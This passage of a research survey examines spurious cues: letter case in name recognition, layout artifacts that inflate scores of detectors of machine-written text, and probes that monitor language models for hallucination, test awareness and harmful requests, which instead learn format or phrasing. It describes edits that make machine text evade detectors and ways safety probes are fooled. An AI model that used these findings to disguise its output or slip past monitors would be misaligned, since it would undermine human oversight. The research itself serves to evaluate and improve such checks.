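| Claude 3.5 | 8.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 15.3 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13.6 | 13.0 |

Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 were more than twice as sensitive to case edits as to the average edit, so letter case clearly affects them. BERT was barely affected, most likely because the researchers used a version that converts its input to lowercase. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the two models that reason before they answer, answers changed about as much after case edits as after other edits. Their answers seem to vary with any change to the sentence rather than depend on capitals in particular. Telling GPT-5 what kind of edit to expect did not consistently help.

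These figures cannot be compared with the drops from 2019, because each test had only about 100 sentences, the edits left most capitals in place, and the measure counts improvements as well as losses. The figures suggest that capitals still influence how large models recognise names, but they do not show how those models would perform on text with no capitals.

### Tasks in which capitals matter little

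Case edits had a much smaller effect on school mathematics problems. The same measure averaged 2.2 over the five larger models when applied to whether the final answer was right.

*OLDIES BUT GOLDIES* (Lupşa, Avram and Lupşa, 2025), a study of Romanian texts, also found that letter case had no substantial effect on the results. The researchers trained six types of classifier to decide which of ten authors had written a text, using counts of short character sequences. They tested both the original texts and lowercase versions. The average accuracy per author differed by at most 0.031 between the two, and this largest difference favored the lowercase versions.

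In each run, however, the training and test texts had the same form, so there was no distribution shift. Mayhew and colleagues' recogniser lost a similar amount, 3.1 points of F1, when both its training and test text were lowercase, but 58 points when only the test text was. The Romanian result therefore shows that capitals add little information about who wrote these texts, but a classifier trained on the original versions could still do badly on lowercase ones.

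In a study published in August 2026, Dillitzer and colleagues tested 13 finished models and changed the case of new text alone. For the seven language models that answer without a separate reasoning phase, converting the whole prompt to lowercase changed scores by at most about 1.7 points on two sets of multiple-choice questions and one reading test. On the smaller sets, that is about two questions. Nobody had fine-tuned these models on data in which case indicated the answer.

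Case had a large effect when it singled out the correct answer. When the researchers put that answer in capitals and everything else in lowercase, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, rose from 29.59% to 44.39%. A user could not get this gain without already knowing the answer, but the result shows that a model can use capitals as a hint without fine-tuning.

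Writing the correct answer in alternating uppercase and lowercase letters drew even more attention to it, but often reduced accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 72.65% to 41.88% when the rest of the prompt was in lowercase. So the amount of attention a phrase receives is a poor guide to how well the model uses it. In the four models that also process images, unusual casing in a picture's description generally shifted attention from the picture to the text.

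The scores of the two text-only reasoning models barely changed under any of these treatments, but they had little room to fall. With normal capitals, the models scored only 3.74% and 0.33% on MMLU-Pro, and 6.84% and 0.85% on ARC-Challenge. Random guessing would give about 10% on the first set and 25% on the second, so the test probably failed to register most of their answers. These results therefore give little support to Dillitzer and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning filters out the effect of letter case.

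## Detectors of machine-written text that read line breaks

Schools, publishers and websites use detectors to judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Reported scores are close to perfect on several of the collections that researchers use to train and compare these detectors. Voznyuk and Grabovoy examined ten sets of scientific documents from six such collections in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026). In three of the sets, spaces, line breaks and a few punctuation marks are enough to tell almost every human text from a machine-written one. This cue arose by accident when people assembled the data, unlike the capitals that Singh added to film reviews on purpose.

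### How the cue got into the data

All three sets contain abstracts of research papers. The human-written ones come from arXiv, a website where researchers post their papers, and language models wrote the others from scratch. M4 came first, and the organisers of two public competitions, SemEval-2024 and COLING-2025, built their sets on it.

The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files and had a median line length of 76 characters. The language models returned each abstract as a single block, so their median line was about 480 characters long. Human and machine-written abstracts differed even more in their use of double spaces. In M4 and SemEval-2024, every human abstract contains at least one double space, but only 2.2% and 2.0% of the machine-written abstracts do. The rule "a double space means a human author" is therefore 99% accurate on the SemEval-2024 abstracts.

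In the COLING-2025 set, double spaces are rare in both classes (4.3% of human abstracts and 6.8% of machine-written ones). But 90.6% of the human abstracts still contain a line break, compared with 26.3% of the machine-written ones. If the classes were equally common, a classifier that checked only for a line break would be right 82% of the time.

To measure how informative such cues are together, Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained a logistic regression on 27 features of a text's form, such as sentence length and the rates of punctuation, digits and line breaks. This surface classifier did not use the words, but its macro-F1 on the three sets was between 0.951 and 0.997. The winner of the SemEval-2024 competition, which also covered other kinds of text, had an accuracy of 97.5%. Just four of the features (line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes) gave an AUROC of at least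 0.943. When the researchers gave all texts the same layout, the surface classifier's macro-F1 fell to between 0.729 and 0.752. On the other seven sets, the same change lowered it by at most 0.027.

Those seven sets are not necessarily harder. A classifier that counts words and word pairs scores at least 0.99 on GPABench2 and CHEAT, two collections in which human and machine text have almost the same layout. Average word length also differs between human and machine text in both collections. Voznyuk and Grabovoy regard this as a real difference in style that a detector may legitimately use. They consider line breaks spurious because they depend on how someone collected the text rather than on who wrote it.

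### From near-perfect scores to one constant answer

The researchers then fine-tuned RoBERTa on each of the ten sets and tested it on the other nine, leaving out test documents that closely resembled any in the training set. After training on one of the three sets of arXiv abstracts, RoBERTa had a macro-F1 of 0.995 to 0.997 on new abstracts from the same set. On each of four sets without the cue, it scored 0.333, which on balanced data means that it gave every document the same label. It most likely labeled them all "machine", including those written by people, because they lacked the layout that had marked human authors in training.

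Accuracy was unlikely to decline gradually here. Singh's most extreme training set still had ten negative reviews in lowercase, but in M4 and SemEval-2024 every human abstract had a double space, so even a detector that weighed the evidence perfectly would have seen no examples of people writing without them. The COLING-2025 set is less extreme: an abstract without a line break was about eight times as likely to be machine-written, which clear evidence from the wording could outweigh. RoBERTa's accuracy also collapsed after training on that set, so it must have relied on layout more heavily than those odds justify, or used finer details of the layout.

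Doughman, Afzal and colleagues (2025) had already reported this kind of drop in *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text*. They trained RoBERTa on M4's arXiv abstracts, and its macro-F1 fell from 0.99 on similar abstracts to 0.33 on those in IDMGSP, a collection of human and machine-written research papers. Punctuation and whitespace were among the features that most influenced its answers. OpenAI's detector, trained on the output of its model GPT-2, scored 0.80 on the same abstracts, so they could be classified. Doughman and colleagues concluded that RoBERTa had overfitted to punctuation, and the later counts of double spaces and line breaks may explain why.

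### A tokenizer that removes the cue

Voznyuk and Grabovoy repeated the training with DeBERTa-v3, a language model of similar size, and it did not learn the cue. Its tokenizer merges repeated spaces into one and discards line breaks, so a wrapped abstract and the same abstract in a single block become the same sequence of tokens. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps repeated spaces and line breaks. The table gives each classifier's macro-F1 on new abstracts from its own training set.

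| Training set | Surface classifier | Surface classifier, uniform layout | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 | 0.687 |
| SemEval-2024 | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.711 |
| COLING-2025 | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.995 | 0.773 |

RoBERTa's scores resemble those of the surface classifier with access to layout, while DeBERTa's resemble those of the one without it. A developer choosing between the two models on these sets would pick RoBERTa by a wide margin, mostly because its tokenizer preserves line breaks.

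The tokenizer does not fully explain DeBERTa's low scores. The classifier that counts words and word pairs scored between 0.880 and 0.917 on these sets, and DeBERTa received the same words. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained DeBERTa for only three passes over the data and acknowledge that a larger or better-tuned model might do better.

### Normalization and reweighting

The most direct repair is to normalize the text. The researchers replaced every run of spaces and line breaks with a single space, replaced curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones, and retrained RoBERTa. Its average macro-F1 on the four sets without the cue rose from 0.333 to 0.652. The result depended heavily on the training set. RoBERTa reached about 0.74 after training on COLING-2025 and 0.68 after SemEval-2024, but only 0.53, barely above chance, after M4.

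On new abstracts from the three training sets, its score dropped by 0.225 on average, to about 0.77. The higher score depended on a cue that other texts lack, so the drop is not a real loss. Two comparisons support this explanation. Normalization changed RoBERTa's scores very little on sets where layout did not matter, and it left DeBERTa's average unchanged at 0.878.

Averaged over all ten training sets, the gap between RoBERTa's score on its own set and its scores on the others shrank from 0.320 to 0.216. About 70% of that reduction came from a lower score on its own set. The average score on other sets rose by only 0.030, so generalization improved less than the smaller gap suggests.

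The researchers also tried reweighting, which resembles the Just Train Twice method in Singh's experiment. Each training example gets a weight of 1 − p, where p is the probability the surface classifier gives to the correct label. An abstract whose layout makes the label obvious, with p = 0.99, counts a fiftieth as much as one with p = 0.5.

Reweighting failed when layout alone almost determined the label. On the SemEval-2024 abstracts, nearly every example had a weight close to zero, and RoBERTa and DeBERTa each gave one answer for every input. DeBERTa's input does not include the line breaks, so the weights must have caused its failure. One probable reason is that only machine-written abstracts broke the layout pattern. Every human abstract contained a double space, but so did some machine-written ones, so the examples with the largest weights were probably mostly machine-written. Unlike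 normalization, reweighting needs such exceptions to work. On GPABench2 and IDMGSP, where the surface classifier was less certain, reweighting raised scores on other sets by 0.003 to 0.015.

Normalization removes only the differences someone has thought of. Before training their detectors, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026, *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*) removed repeated spaces, bullet points, section titles and stock openings such as "Certainly!" from both human and machine-written texts. The detectors were nearly perfect on familiar data but still lost much of their accuracy on texts from new prompts, new language models or new subject areas. Some of these losses correlated with changes in features such as passive voice and short sentences, but none of the 80 features they measured explained all the losses.

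Differences in text length can also remain after normalization. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, removed differences in quotation marks, dashes, spaces and invisible characters from a collection of Kazakh texts. A logistic regression on 23 surface statistics still separated human from machine-written passages with an AUROC of 0.979. The machine-written passages had a median length of 153 words, compared with 175 for the human ones. Among the machine-written passages, 18.5% had fewer than 120 words, compared with 0.5% of the human ones. A detector fine-tuned on this data wrongly flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages but 24.4% of human passages cut to 50 words. In a later version, Ozaman shortened many human training passages to match the machine-written ones and added short excerpts from both classes. This lowered the share of 50-word human excerpts that were wrongly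 flagged from 26.9% to 13.2%.

### Changing only the line breaks

The drop in RoBERTa's accuracy shows what a detector can learn from the arXiv abstracts. To test whether detectors that people already use rely on layout, Voznyuk and Grabovoy changed the layout of texts while keeping their words. They first measured how human and machine-written documents in each set differed in line length, double spaces, quotation marks and dashes. A program then gave machine-written documents the human layout and checked that every letter and digit was still there in the same order.

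Any edit might change some of a detector's answers, so the program also made a second copy of each document as a placebo, with the typical layout of machine-written text. The placebo involves the same kind of editing but does not move the text towards the human class. If a detector correctly recognises 100 machine-written documents, then changes its answer on 50 of them after they get the human layout and on 10 after the placebo, the net share of reversed decisions is 50% − 10% = 40%.

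The researchers tested three public detectors, none trained on these sets. The one that reacted most strongly came with HC3, a collection of questions with answers from people and ChatGPT. The table shows its results on 500 machine-written documents from each set. A negative number means the machine layout made documents look more human than the human layout did.

| Set | Recognised before the edit | Correct decisions reversed, net of placebo | Mean drop in machine score, net of placebo |
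|---|---|---|---|
| M4 abstracts | 36.6% | 57.9% | 0.267 |
| SemEval-2024 abstracts | 31.8% | 45.3% | 0.200 |
| COLING-2025 abstracts | 44.4% | 42.3% | 0.207 |
| CHEAT | 63.2% | −1.6% | −0.010 |
| IDMGSP | 47.8% | −33.9% | −0.171 |

The new line breaks reversed the HC3 detector's decision on 42% to 58% of the arXiv abstracts it had correctly recognised as machine-written. The paper's abstract gives 20–27%, which matches the drop in score instead. In M4, the detector recognised 183 of the 500 machine-written abstracts, and the human layout reversed about 106 more of those decisions than the placebo did.

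Measuring the effect only on recognised documents could exaggerate it, because a weak detector may recognise mainly those with the most machine-like layout, and imposing the human layout changes these the most. Voznyuk and Grabovoy therefore prefer the drop in score, averaged over all 500 documents. The score runs from 0 to 1, so a drop of 0.20 to 0.27 is substantial.

IDMGSP provides a stronger check because the layout difference is reversed in that set, with line breaks in 24% of the machine-written introductions and none of the human ones. If the detector treats line breaks as a sign of a human author, the machine layout should reverse more of its correct decisions than the human layout does. The machine layout reversed 41.8% of them, compared with 7.9% for the human layout. In CHEAT, where layout does not differ between the classes, the test showed almost no effect.

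OpenAI's GPT-2 detector was less sensitive, with net reversals of 23% to 35% on the arXiv abstracts. The third detector, RADAR, whose developers trained it against a program that rewords machine text, had an average score change of −0.004. Adding line breaks to machine-written text led all three detectors to miss some of it, but removing them from human documents rarely led to a false detection, changing at most 2% of the correct answers.

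### An easy benchmark did not predict poor transfer

Voznyuk and Grabovoy found no relation across their ten sets between how well simple surface features solve a benchmark and how much accuracy detectors trained on it lose on other sets. The surface classifier's macro-F1 had a rank correlation of −0.164 with that loss, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AUROC of the four layout features had a correlation of −0.236. Both correlations are slightly negative, where one might expect positive ones, but ten sets are too few for precise estimates.

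The relation could be missing for at least two reasons. First, the three sets of arXiv abstracts share the same cue, so it probably still helps a detector trained on one of them to classify the other two. Those results raise the detector's average and partly hide the collapse elsewhere. Second, detectors also transfer badly for reasons unrelated to layout. A detector trained on the computer science abstracts in GPABench2 scored 0.995 on that set but averaged about 0.73 on the others. DeBERTa, which could not detect the line breaks, averaged 0.649 on other sets, close to RoBERTa's 0.662 before normalization.

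The surface classifier's macro-F1 had a rank correlation of 0.939 with the share of the HC3 detector's decisions that re-wrapping reversed. A quick check of surface features can therefore help identify benchmarks on which layout may mislead a detector, but a detector trained on a benchmark that passes the check may still generalize badly.

### Small edits to letter case and layout

Letter case can also affect detectors whose developers never intended it as a cue, although the effect varies as widely as it does in name recognition. In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built a collection of more than six million texts from 11 language models and used it to test 12 detectors. The collection includes text edited in 11 ways. One edit switched the case of the first letter in 5% of the tokens, and another added paragraph breaks between some sentences.

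Dugan and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of human texts. The table gives the percentage of machine-written texts that some of the detectors then recognised.

| Detector | No edit | Letter case | Paragraph breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 79.6 | 73.8 | 71.7 |
| RADAR | 70.9 | 70.4 | 73.7 |
| GPTZero | 66.5 | 56.5 | 66.2 |
| GPT-2 detector | 59.1 | 18.8 | 56.9 |
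| HC3 detector | 44.8 | 31.7 | 5.2 |

Changing one letter in every twentieth token reduced the GPT-2 detector's correct detections by more than two-thirds. Its results also fell sharply after misspellings (to 43.8%) and missing articles (to 37.1%). It may treat mistakes in general as a sign of a human author, since the GPT-2 texts in its training data probably contained few of them. Binoculars' results fell much less. It needs no labeled training texts because it compares how predictable a text is to two closely related language models.

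The HC3 detector's drop to 5.2% after paragraph breaks is consistent with the re-wrapping result, where it was also the most sensitive detector. The GPT-2 detector barely reacted to paragraph breaks, even though re-wrapping reversed many of its decisions. It may respond to line breaks in the middle of a sentence, or to double spaces, rather than to line breaks in general.

Training on edited texts can prevent most of these losses. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the same collection in which participants knew the language models, subject areas and edits in advance. The best detectors recognised 99.3% of unedited and 97.7% of edited machine text while wrongly flagging 5% of human text. The competition did not test unfamiliar edits.

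### One-sided and two-sided scoring

Most such tests edit the machine-written texts and compare them with untouched human texts. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, call this one-sided scoring. It suits the case of someone who tries to disguise machine-written text, but people's own writing also goes through spelling checkers, formatting software and copying between programs. In two-sided scoring, both classes get the same edit. If H and M are the detector's scores for unedited human and machine text, and H′ and M′ its scores after the edit, then

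one-sided AUROC = AUROC(H, M′), and two-sided AUROC = AUROC(H′, M′).

Shill and Nandi tested nine detectors on 1,440 human-written and 720 machine-written source texts sampled from RAID. The table includes an older method, log-likelihood, which scores a text by the average log-probability a language model gives to each token. Machine-written text tends to be more predictable and so to score higher.

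| Detector | Edit | AUROC without edit | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | Letter case | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Log-likelihood | Letter case | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| HC3 detector | Paragraph breaks | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Log-likelihood | Invisible characters | 0.752 | 0.996 | 0.576 |

Case edits hardly affect Binoculars, whether or not the human text is edited too. For log-likelihood, they seem harmful only when the human text is left unedited. Unusual capitals make any text less predictable, so edited machine text looks more human, but editing the human text as well makes it less predictable too and preserves the ranking. A fixed threshold still misses more machine text after the edits. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unedited human text, the share of machine text detected fell from 21% to 16% for log-likelihood and from 74% to 67% for Binoculars.

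The HC3 detector shows the same pattern with paragraph breaks. When only the machine text has added breaks, the AUROC is 0.39, below chance, because the machine text tends to rank below the human text. When both classes have the breaks, the AUROC is 0.68, close to the original 0.72. The detector's scores therefore contain information about authorship besides layout, and the breaks mostly shift those scores.

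Invisible characters, which a program can read but a person cannot see, are more misleading. Log-likelihood detects the characters themselves, so it looks almost perfect under one-sided scoring, where only the machine text contains them. When human text contains them too, the AUROC is 0.576, not far above chance. At the threshold that flagged 1% of unedited human text, log-likelihood flagged 98% of human text with the characters added.

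The apparent gain arises because one-sided scoring compares altered machine text with unaltered human text. Shill and Nandi measured shifts in units of the original distance between the average human and machine scores, so if the human average starts at 0, the machine average starts at 1. In their example, invisible characters raised human scores by 2.3 units and machine scores by 1.4, which moves the averages to 2.3 and 2.4. One-sided scoring compares 0 with 2.4, a gap of 2.4 units, while two-sided scoring compares 2.3 with 2.4, a gap of only 0.1.

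Across all combinations of nine detectors and eleven edits, one-sided scoring showed 18 significant gains in AUROC, while two-sided scoring showed no significant gains and 39 significant losses. Results were similar on a second collection, DetectRL, with 13 significant gains under one-sided scoring, and no significant gains and 54 losses under two-sided scoring.

A detector that does better on ordinary text can also wrongly flag more edited human text. Fast-DetectGPT checks whether a text's words are more probable than the alternatives a language model would have offered. With a stronger pair of language models, its AUROC on unedited text rose from 0.828 to 0.854, but it also flagged 99.9% of human texts containing invisible characters as machine-written, up from 2%. Shill and Nandi recommend that researchers always report the error rate on edited human text alongside the detection rate on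 edited machine text.

### What cleaning the text restores

A program can clean up some of these edits. Shill and Nandi deleted invisible characters, replaced letters from other alphabets with the Latin letters they resemble, and reduced repeated spaces to one, then rescored the texts with the original thresholds. Deleting invisible characters restored 97% of the affected documents exactly, and log-likelihood's false-alarm rate on them fell back from 98.5% to 1.0%. Cleaning brought all nine detectors back to between 90% and 100% of their original detection rates on texts with extra spaces, and to between 86% and 104% on texts with look-alike letters.

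More thorough cleaning did not work better. Shill and Nandi used a table of 47 look-alike characters and compared it with a standard list of 1,861. The longer list altered 15% of untouched documents, while the short table altered 3%. The longer list also increased false alarms on ordinary human text for four of the nine detectors. Normalization can itself cause a distribution shift if the detector's developers did not apply it to their training data.

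The cleaning did not undo changes of letter case, since the edited text does not show which capitals the writer intended. Converting everything to lowercase would make the edited and unedited versions identical, but a detector that relies on normal capitals might then do worse, as name recognisers do. Cleaning also cannot restore replaced words, because the originals are no longer in the text. Replacing words with synonyms had the largest effect on Binoculars in one-sided scoring, reducing its AUROC from 0.85 to 0.67.

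Ozaman restored nearly all of a detector's performance by normalizing the text. Kazakhstan is moving from the Cyrillic alphabet to a Latin-based one, so the same sentence can appear in two scripts. A detector trained on Cyrillic text recognised 98.8% of machine-written passages from familiar language models. When Ozaman converted both human and machine passages to the Latin alphabet, the detector recognised none of the machine-written ones, and its AUROC fell to 0.384. Converting the text back to Cyrillic before scoring raised detection to 99.0% without retraining. However, Ozaman's program had produced the Latin text, and people's own spelling would be harder to convert back.

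### A cue that reverses direction

A cue can also still affect a detector's score but indicate the wrong class. In *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) further trained three language models on books by seven authors, including Jane Austen and Charles Dickens, and had them continue passages in each author's style. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.990 on general text from ChatGPT, but only 0.087 to 0.332 on the literary imitations, depending on the model. At the lowest AUROC, it rated a genuine passage as more machine-like than an imitation about 91% of the time.

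Gao and colleagues link the reversal to variety in the text. Many detectors assume that people write more varied text than machines do, but the imitations could be more varied and less coherent than the originals. Reversing the detector's answers would raise the lowest AUROC to 0.913, but the reversed detector would fail on ordinary text, so a user would have to know beforehand that the texts were imitations.

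Imitation does not always cause a reversal. When larger models imitated bloggers from a few sample posts, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC ranged from 0.576 for GPT-4o to 0.995 for Qwen2.5-72B. The literary imitators were smaller models with extra training, which may have made their text unusually erratic.

### Current commercial detectors

Most of the detectors in these experiments are free research tools, but *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) found that commercial detectors clearly outperformed open-source ones on every measure. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, at their default settings. The human texts were 495 passages from 99 authors, all written before the release of ChatGPT.

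According to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai each missed at most 0.7% of the machine-written passages when the language models had only a simple prompt. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19. When the language models had to imitate an author's style from five writing samples, the detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the passages, which is still far from chance. They did worst on scientific writing, where they missed between 24% and 29% of the imitations.

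## Probes that read formatting instead of what a model knows

Developers also use probes to monitor language models. A probe can flag when a model's activations indicate that it is making up an answer or handling a dangerous request. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. But a probe can score well by relying on the layout of its training examples, just as detectors of machine-written text can.

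A researcher trains the probe on the unchanged model's activations at one layer, taken from the last token or averaged over several tokens. High accuracy on new texts from the same collection shows that the activations contain something correlated with the label, but not what it is or whether the model uses it. This problem is worse for weak features, and lying and sycophancy were among the weakest in the text contests.

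### Hallucination detectors that recognise the task

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues examined this problem in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025). Hallucinations are claims in a model's answer that are false or have no support in its source text. The researchers used RAGTruth, a collection of model answers that people had checked. The answers come from three tasks: answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from data in JSON, a format full of brackets and field names. People found hallucinations in 86% of Llama 2 7B's business descriptions, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries.

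A detector can therefore raise its score a lot by recognising the task. The researchers wrote a rule that labels every business description a hallucination and everything else free of hallucination. The rule's AUROC was 0.712. ReDeEP, the best published detector, measures how much the model draws on the source text and how much on its own memory. It scored 0.733 or 0.746, depending on the version. SAPLMA, a small neural network trained on activations, scored 0.704, slightly below the rule.

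The rule's score follows from the mix of tasks. In the test data, the hallucination rates work out to 82% for business descriptions and 35% and 34% for the other two tasks, so business descriptions make up 54.4% of the hallucinated answers but only 12.1% of the sound ones. These shares are the rule's true and false positive rates. The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is ½(1 + true positive rate − false positive rate), which here is ½(1 + 0.544 − 0.121) = 0.712.

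Similar scores don't prove that ReDeEP recognises the task. Scoring each task separately gives better evidence, because the task then gives no information about the label. The version that scored 0.733 overall fell to 0.636 on questions, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on business descriptions. A linear probe identified the JSON prompts with an AUROC of 1.0, so the cue is available inside the model. Linear probes also found some evidence of hallucination within single tasks, scoring between 0.64 and 0.69 at the best layer.

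That evidence did not carry over to new data. When the researchers trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on questions from SQuAD, the AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55, so no new threshold could have helped much. However, the definition of a hallucination also changed, because a language model judged the SQuAD answers and people judged the RAGTruth ones. Scores were usually near 0.5 between tasks within RAGTruth as well, though SAPLMA reached 0.65 on business descriptions after training on summaries.

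A probe can fail on new data even when the activations still contain the information. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes for whether an answer is correct did worse on other datasets, although probes trained on those datasets still did well. The relation between the activations and correctness had changed. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a 37.9% drop in performance for probes of language proficiency, whose predictions tended to follow the language and topic of a text.

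### Three kinds of reasoning from three datasets

In RAGTruth the task only partly predicts the label, but in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the source dataset predicts it perfectly. The researchers asked whether Qwen3-14B has distinct internal states for deduction (applying rules), induction (generalising from cases) and abduction (choosing the best explanation). As is common in such research, they took each kind of reasoning from a different dataset (LogiQA 2.0, ARC-Challenge and αNLI), using 250 questions from each. A probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

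A probe trained to name the dataset necessarily scored 100% too, because the two sets of labels divide the questions in the same way. The datasets differ in format: αNLI offers two possible answers and the others offer four. But a probe was still nearly perfect on the two datasets with four options, so it must have used something besides the number of options. Vocabulary and subject matter are likely candidates, because ARC-Challenge consists of science questions.

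To remove the confounds, the researchers then used a regression to predict each activation from the dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on what was left. Its accuracy was about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They concluded that format explains the whole separation.

The test cannot support that conclusion. The dataset determines the label, so the regression subtracts roughly the average activation of each class. Suppose that deductive questions cluster around 5 on some axis, inductive ones around 0 and abductive ones around −5. After the subtraction, all three cluster around 0, whatever the axis represents. Logistic regression gains nothing from a feature with the same average in every class, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented the three kinds of reasoning perfectly.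 Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the removal may have deleted real signal. They suggest removing only the number of options and the response length, but leave that test to future work.

The paper also reports 33.3% accuracy for a classifier that saw only the number of options, which looks wrong. Two options always mean αNLI, and guessing between the other two datasets is right half the time, so the classifier should have scored 66.7%.

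### What else removal deletes

Removing a cue can also cause damage when the cue and the label are only partly correlated. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) analysed null-space projection, which trains a linear probe to predict the cue, deletes the component of every activation along the probe's direction, and repeats the process to remove any remaining traces of the cue.

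A probe for the cue may also use features of the label. Let m be the intended feature and p the cue, and suppose the probe's direction is 0.6m + 0.8p instead of p alone. Deleting that direction turns m into 0.64m − 0.48p, so a classifier that used only m before the removal now depends on the cue.

Kumar and colleagues tested cue removal on classifiers that had never learned the cue, because it had the same value throughout their training data. Successful removal should leave such a classifier unchanged. In one test, the classifier had to recognise contradictions between two sentences, and the cue was the presence of negation words. Repeated projection reduced the classifier to random guessing whenever the data used for the removal had any correlation between cue and label. In two tasks with tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. A drop in accuracy after removal therefore does not prove that a classifier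 relied on the cue. Stopping the projection early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task, the classifier had become more dependent on the cue by the time its accuracy started to fall.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) looks for a projection that keeps more of the useful information while still hiding the cue from every linear classifier. Even if the projection did this perfectly, the model might still be able to use the cue nonlinearly. Singh's penalty on overlapping probe directions has the same limit.

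### Starting at layer 0

A simpler check is to train the probe at layer 0, the input embedding, which is the vector the model looks up for each token before it processes the text. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, trained sentiment probes on Gemma 3 1B, using short prompts with a positive or negative adjective. Accuracy on 48 new prompts was already 100% at layer 0 and stayed there through most of the model. None of the test adjectives had appeared in training, but words such as "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar embeddings, so the probe could classify a new adjective by its resemblance to familiar ones.

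The probe therefore needed nothing that the model computed from the prompt. The curve could have looked the same if all the positive prompts had been in capitals. A flat curve at 100% shows that single tokens are enough to identify the label, but not whether the probe relies on their meaning or their form.

Leung then changed the task so that no single word was enough. Half of the prompts negated the adjective, which made "not terrible" positive and "not wonderful" negative. The probe's accuracy now depended on the layer:

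| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with negation | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The result at layer 0 follows from averaging the embeddings, which makes the probe's score a sum of one term for the adjective and one for the presence or absence of "not". A correct probe would give "wonderful" and "not terrible" positive scores and "terrible" and "not wonderful" negative ones, so the first pair would have a positive total and the second a negative total. But both totals contain the same four terms and must be equal, so no choice of weights gets all four phrases right.

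Early probes for truth also failed on negated sentences, which suggested that they had learned something that merely correlated with truth in their training data (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026).

A curve that starts at chance does not rule out a surface cue. Some cues, such as the number of answer options, depend on several tokens and may become readable only in later layers. Sahoo and colleagues' probe was close to chance in the early layers, but it used only the last token of each prompt, and every prompt ended with the same words, so at layer 0 it received the same input for all 750 questions. A rising curve shows only where a property becomes readable, not which parts of the model compute it.

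### Matching the examples

Researchers can avoid many of these difficulties by building data in which format and label vary independently. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for probes meant to detect whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually train such probes to separate benchmark questions from chat messages. Devbunova matched the two groups on length and added the missing combinations: ordinary requests that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and conversational prompts from a dialogue test. The table gives the percentage of each group that probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified as a test.

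| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational tests | Ordinary requests | Ordinary requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and ordinary requests | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four groups | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

If the four groups were equally common, the first probe's accuracy would be 51%, because it almost always follows the format. The second probe would reach 98%. Rewriting requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on the first probe, so it was responding to the template rather than the style.

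The second probe's success is harder to interpret. Its test examples came from the same four sources as its training examples. A language model had rewritten only the ordinary requests, so the probe could have used traces of the rewriting to distinguish them from real benchmark questions. Devbunova also describes the dialogue prompts as an approximation of a conversational test. Matching rules out the matched cues, but the sources may still differ in other ways.

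For probes that detect harmful requests, wording is the more obvious cue. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that such probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from familiar datasets. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well. On unfamiliar datasets, one probe recognised 0.0% of the harmful requests and 89.8% of the harmless ones, an average of 45%.

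Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content and keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless requests. After GPT-4o also rephrased the requests, the probes classified 83% to 100% correctly, so they had been relying on the phrasing. Yet three of the underlying models could recognise harm, classifying at least 96.5% of requests correctly when the researchers asked them directly.

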